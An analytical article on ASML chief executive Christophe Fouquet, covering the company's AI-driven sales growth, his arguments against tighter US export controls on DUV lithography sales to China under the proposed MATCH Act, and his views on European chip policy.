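| 2024 | €28.3 billion | +3% | €7.6 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | +16% | €9.6 billion |
| 2026 (October forecast) | €44–45 billion | about +36% | no forecast |

ASML made a profit of €10.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Its sales forecast depends heavily on the last quarter, which ASML expects to bring in about a third of the year's sales.

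Most of this growth comes from demand for AI chips. Fouquet names AI investment as the main reason customers keep raising their forecasts. The boom also exceeded ASML's own expectations. In January 2026 ASML (2026) expected sales of at least €34 billion for the year. It raised that minimum to €36 billion in April, €43 billion in July and €44 billion in October. Fouquet could not have created €10 billion of extra demand in those nine months. The October figure also matches the bottom of the €44 billion to €60 billion range that ASML had given for 2030, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. ASML first published that range in 2022, under Wennink.

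Customers also had nowhere else to buy EUV machines, an advantage that any successor to Wennink would have inherited.

His management probably made more difference to how much of the demand ASML could meet. ASML needed faster production and more upgrades to deliver billions of euros more than planned within the year, and he was in charge of both. The company does not publish figures separating their effect from that of higher prices or a shift toward more expensive machines. His decisions should be easier to judge in 2027 and 2028 because, if demand holds up, sales in those years will depend mainly on how many machines ASML can build.

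## His public positions on export controls, China, AI and Europe

Governments also affect how many machines ASML can sell, because export controls limit what it may ship to China. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). That is about €9 billion on the October forecast. Fouquet therefore has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a detailed knowledge of the machines.

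### What ASML may sell to China

ASML is not allowed to sell EUV machines to China. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The rules for DUV machines depend on the model. The Netherlands began controlling the newer immersion machines in 2023, and Asia Times reports that by January 2024 the Dutch government had revoked licences for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. In September 2024 the government extended the licence requirement to older immersion models, including the NXT:1980i. Fortune (2024) reported that the United States has also pressed the Dutch to stop ASML servicing machines that Chinese companies already own.

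A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would go much further. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have these effects:

| Machine | Rule in 2026 | Under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | No sales to China | No sales |
| Newer immersion DUV | Needs a Dutch licence, which the most advanced models do not get | No sales |
| Older immersion DUV | Needs a Dutch licence; ASML still ships some | No sales |
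| DUV without immersion | Generally allowed | No sales to advanced Chinese fabs or named companies; officials would decide the rest |

The named companies include Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The bill would also end servicing at their fabs, including repairs, software updates and remote troubleshooting. It exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to impose the rules on their companies by claiming authority over foreign products that contain any American parts or depend on American technology. ASML could hardly avoid this, since its EUV light sources and many of its DUV ones come from Cymer, its American subsidiary.

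The bill's text can still change, and Tom's Hardware reports that the House version has already dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool. But the bill's chances improved when its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that, as of 5 December, Congress aimed to hold the final vote before its end-of-year break.

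### The generation gap

Fouquet's alternative is a "generation gap", which means selling China older tools while withholding the newest. He explained it to TechCrunch in May 2026, in an interview republished as AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, and to the news site Semafor on 25 November. The argument runs as follows:

1. The newest tools give a country a real advantage, so China should not have them.
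2. China will accept depending on foreign suppliers as long as it can buy older tools.
3. A total cutoff would push China to build its own tools, which no foreign government could control.
4. Selling older tools therefore keeps more control over China's chip industry than selling nothing.

Fouquet's example is the machine ASML now ships to China, which it "first shipped in 2015", a date that fits the NXT:1980 series. He credits the general idea to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells China AI chips less advanced than its best ones.

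In the published interview, Fouquet says that Nvidia keeps a gap of about eight generations and that ASML is "looking at two or three". The numbers are probably swapped, because the H200, the Nvidia chip that Washington cleared for China, is only about two generations old, and Fouquet then said there was "room for rationalization" in ASML's case. If so, he was asking for looser rules than today's, as well as opposing tighter ones.

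The effect of this principle also depends on what counts as a generation. ASML has launched at least three newer immersion models since the 2015 machine, or eight or more newer models including EUV. If all of these count as generations, a gap of two or three would let China buy older EUV machines, though Fouquet did not ask for that in the TechCrunch interview.

### What China can make with older machines

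The most direct objection is that older machines are good enough to make AI chips. According to Asia Times, the NXT:1980 series can produce 14-to-16-nanometre-class chips in a single exposure and 7-to-10-nanometre-class chips with multiple patterning. (These names refer to generations of chip technology, not the actual size of a chip's features.) IO+ reports that Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on multiple patterning.

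Fouquet concedes the point, but told Semafor that the method takes many extra steps and gives poor yields, meaning that a smaller share of the chips work. A simplified example shows how the two problems add up. Suppose a chip has ten layers that EUV can print in one exposure each, while immersion DUV needs four. Suppose also that each exposure, with the processing that follows, ruins 1 per cent of the chips:

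| | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for the ten layers | 10 | 40 |
| Share of chips that work | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% | 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% |

To make the same number of working chips, the DUV fab has to process about a third more wafers, with four times as many exposures on each. That comes to more than five times as many exposures in all.

This makes the chips expensive, but a government that badly wants them can pay. It also means that the number of immersion machines in China limits how many AI chips the country can produce, so each additional machine lets it make more. Fouquet's reply therefore strongly supports the view that withholding EUV has worked, but it is a weak argument for continuing to sell DUV. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and may now have more than 300 in operation.

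### Would China build its own machines anyway?

China has been buying ASML's machines while trying to replace them, which casts doubt on Fouquet's claim that it will accept dependence. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from a Chinese start-up, and reports in July 2026 described China building its own DUV machines.

A weaker claim, that a cutoff would speed up China's development of its own machines, is easier to defend. A new toolmaker needs customers who will run its machines in production and report what goes wrong. While Chinese fabs can buy from ASML, few will want to risk their output on an unproven local machine. A cutoff would force them to use local machines and give the local toolmaker a large captive market. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing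 technology.

But Beijing can create some of that demand itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions where no suitable local tool existed. China needs those exceptions most in lithography. So continued sales by ASML probably slow its Chinese rivals, but they have not persuaded China to give up on having its own machines.

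### The dispute over EUV in China

Fouquet denies that China has an EUV machine. He told TechCrunch that ASML knows the location of every machine it has shipped, and that customers are either still using them or have returned them in pieces. ASML also keeps its staff in China away from EUV documents and training. "To reverse-engineer anything, you first need to have the machine," he said, and he saw "very little, if any, progress at all" there.

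Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML denied the accusation. The account of the meetings came from a Bloomberg report citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. ASML has much better records of its own machines than any outsider, but it could also suffer badly from admitting that it had lost one.

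China may not need a complete ASML machine to make progress. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, partly with components from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The report is consistent with Fouquet's denial that an ASML machine is in China, but it contradicts his claim of almost no progress. Separating staff inside China also does not address engineers who learned about EUV elsewhere and then left the company.

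A prototype is a long way from a product. Fouquet points out that ASML produced its first EUV image about 30 years ago and needed another 20 years to build a machine fit for factories. In early 2025 he estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind, Chen reports in *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*.

That estimate is in tension with his warnings about Chinese competition, because the further behind China is, the longer a strong competitor would take to appear after a cutoff. His best answer is probably a remark about Substrate, an American start-up that hopes to compete with ASML. He said ASML could build an EUV machine only because 80 per cent of it already existed, thanks to earlier products. If China had to develop a complete DUV industry, it would acquire much of the same foundation. But Chinese engineers can also learn from the DUV machines ASML sells to China.

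### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of the MATCH Act cite the military value of AI. The bill describes advanced computing as transforming "military affairs and the balance of power", and links Chinese chipmakers to their government's programme for sharing civilian technology with the armed forces. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", because China cannot yet make enough good machines itself.

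They also object to the gaps between national rules. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, argues that controls should apply equally to American and allied companies, because otherwise a Chinese fab can buy from one country what another doesn't let its companies sell.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, disputes Fouquet's account of Chinese motives. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will build its own industry regardless and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, selling machines to China now will not keep it dependent on ASML and will only help it until it no longer needs the company.

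The two sides are also thinking about different time periods. A ban could reduce China's output of AI chips for several years but lead to a stronger Chinese competitor in the 2030s. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI will be decisive should accept that trade, while someone who cares more about long-term control of the supply chain should not.

Ending maintenance is riskier than banning new sales. It would take effect quickly, because lithography machines need constant attention. But critics cited by IO+ warn that Chinese companies might respond by dismantling and copying the machines they have. China could also restrict exports of raw materials. It has adopted decrees that heavily penalize foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both those decrees and the sanctions.

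### ASML's interest in the outcome

China accounted for about a quarter of ASML's sales in 2023, according to Fortune. Its share is lower in 2026, but because ASML has grown, sales to China have risen from roughly €7 billion to €9 billion. In October Fouquet said he expected the construction of new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 sales by about 10 per cent, only half of China's current share of sales. One possible reason for the gap is that ASML cannot meet demand, so it could sell some machines meant for China to other customers. The controls would cost it more in a weaker market.

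A financial interest does not make Fouquet's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check which parts go against that interest. Agreeing that China should not get the newest machines costs ASML nothing, because the rules already ban those sales. The dispute is over older machines and servicing, which do earn the company money.

### How his position has changed since 2024

Fouquet began by questioning Washington's motives, saying in September 2024 that it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that US export controls were about national security (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*). The next month he predicted more American pressure and asked, "What is right for Europe?" (Bloomberg Government, 2024, *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions*).

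By 2026 he was more willing to accept the security case for some controls. He told the Financial Times in September that concerns about certain technologies were obvious and legitimate, but that excessive limits would leave China without hope and drive it to develop its own. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) quotes the interview in *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026).

Fouquet opposed tighter limits on DUV in both years. The main change is in his argument, which moved from whether the controls are really about security to how strict they need to be. Diplomacy may partly explain this. He told TechCrunch that he had been to Washington many times and described a "good dialogue" with the administration, which would be harder to maintain if he were accusing it of protectionism.

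### Artificial intelligence

Fouquet told TechCrunch that he had not seen the AI boom coming "at all". He calls AI "the next revolution, not only industrial but societal", and says that people at ASML sometimes wake up and check that it is really happening. He expects chips to remain scarce, and said the largest cloud companies would probably complain of shortages for two, three or even five years. The interview did not cover AI safety or the risks of AI.

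His view of AI makes his position on China harder to defend. If AI changes society as much as he expects, even a few years' lead in AI chips could be very valuable, which is the main reason the MATCH Act's supporters want to stop the sale of older machines.

### European industrial policy

On 5 May 2026, Fouquet and the heads of six other European technology companies published an opinion piece in newspapers in eight countries. They called for swift government action to protect Europe's place in technology and described Europe's loss of competitiveness as "a crisis largely of our own making", according to ASML (2026).

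A month later he warned the EU against letting officials direct chip supplies or run "strategic projects", 鉅亨網 reports. He asked how Europe could intervene in a supply chain it did not have, and wanted it to help strong European companies grow instead. This is consistent with his earlier statement if governments should improve business conditions and leave production decisions to companies.

His objection is strongest for advanced chips, because the EU cannot order a fab in Taiwan to serve European customers first. It is weaker for the older chips used in cars and industrial equipment, because companies make some of these in Europe. Chip shortages in 2021 stopped production at European car factories. The EU's 2023 Chips Act already allows the European Commission to require some subsidised fabs to prioritise critical orders in a crisis.

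Fouquet also argues that Europe needs to create demand for chips as well as places to make them. A modern fab costs so much that it has to run close to full capacity to pay for itself, and a construction subsidy does not bring in customers. In 2025, for example, Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion site in Magdeburg, Germany, despite the offer of about €10 billion in German subsidies. Its new chief executive had concluded that the company had invested too much without enough demand.

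More European demand would also help ASML, which sells almost nothing in Europe. Some analysts cited by IO+ argue that the company will remain exposed to pressure from Washington and Beijing until Europe has its own market for advanced chips. Fouquet does not seem to expect such a market soon. In a 2024 interview published by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, he predicted that Asia would remain the centre of the chip industry despite Western efforts to bring production home.
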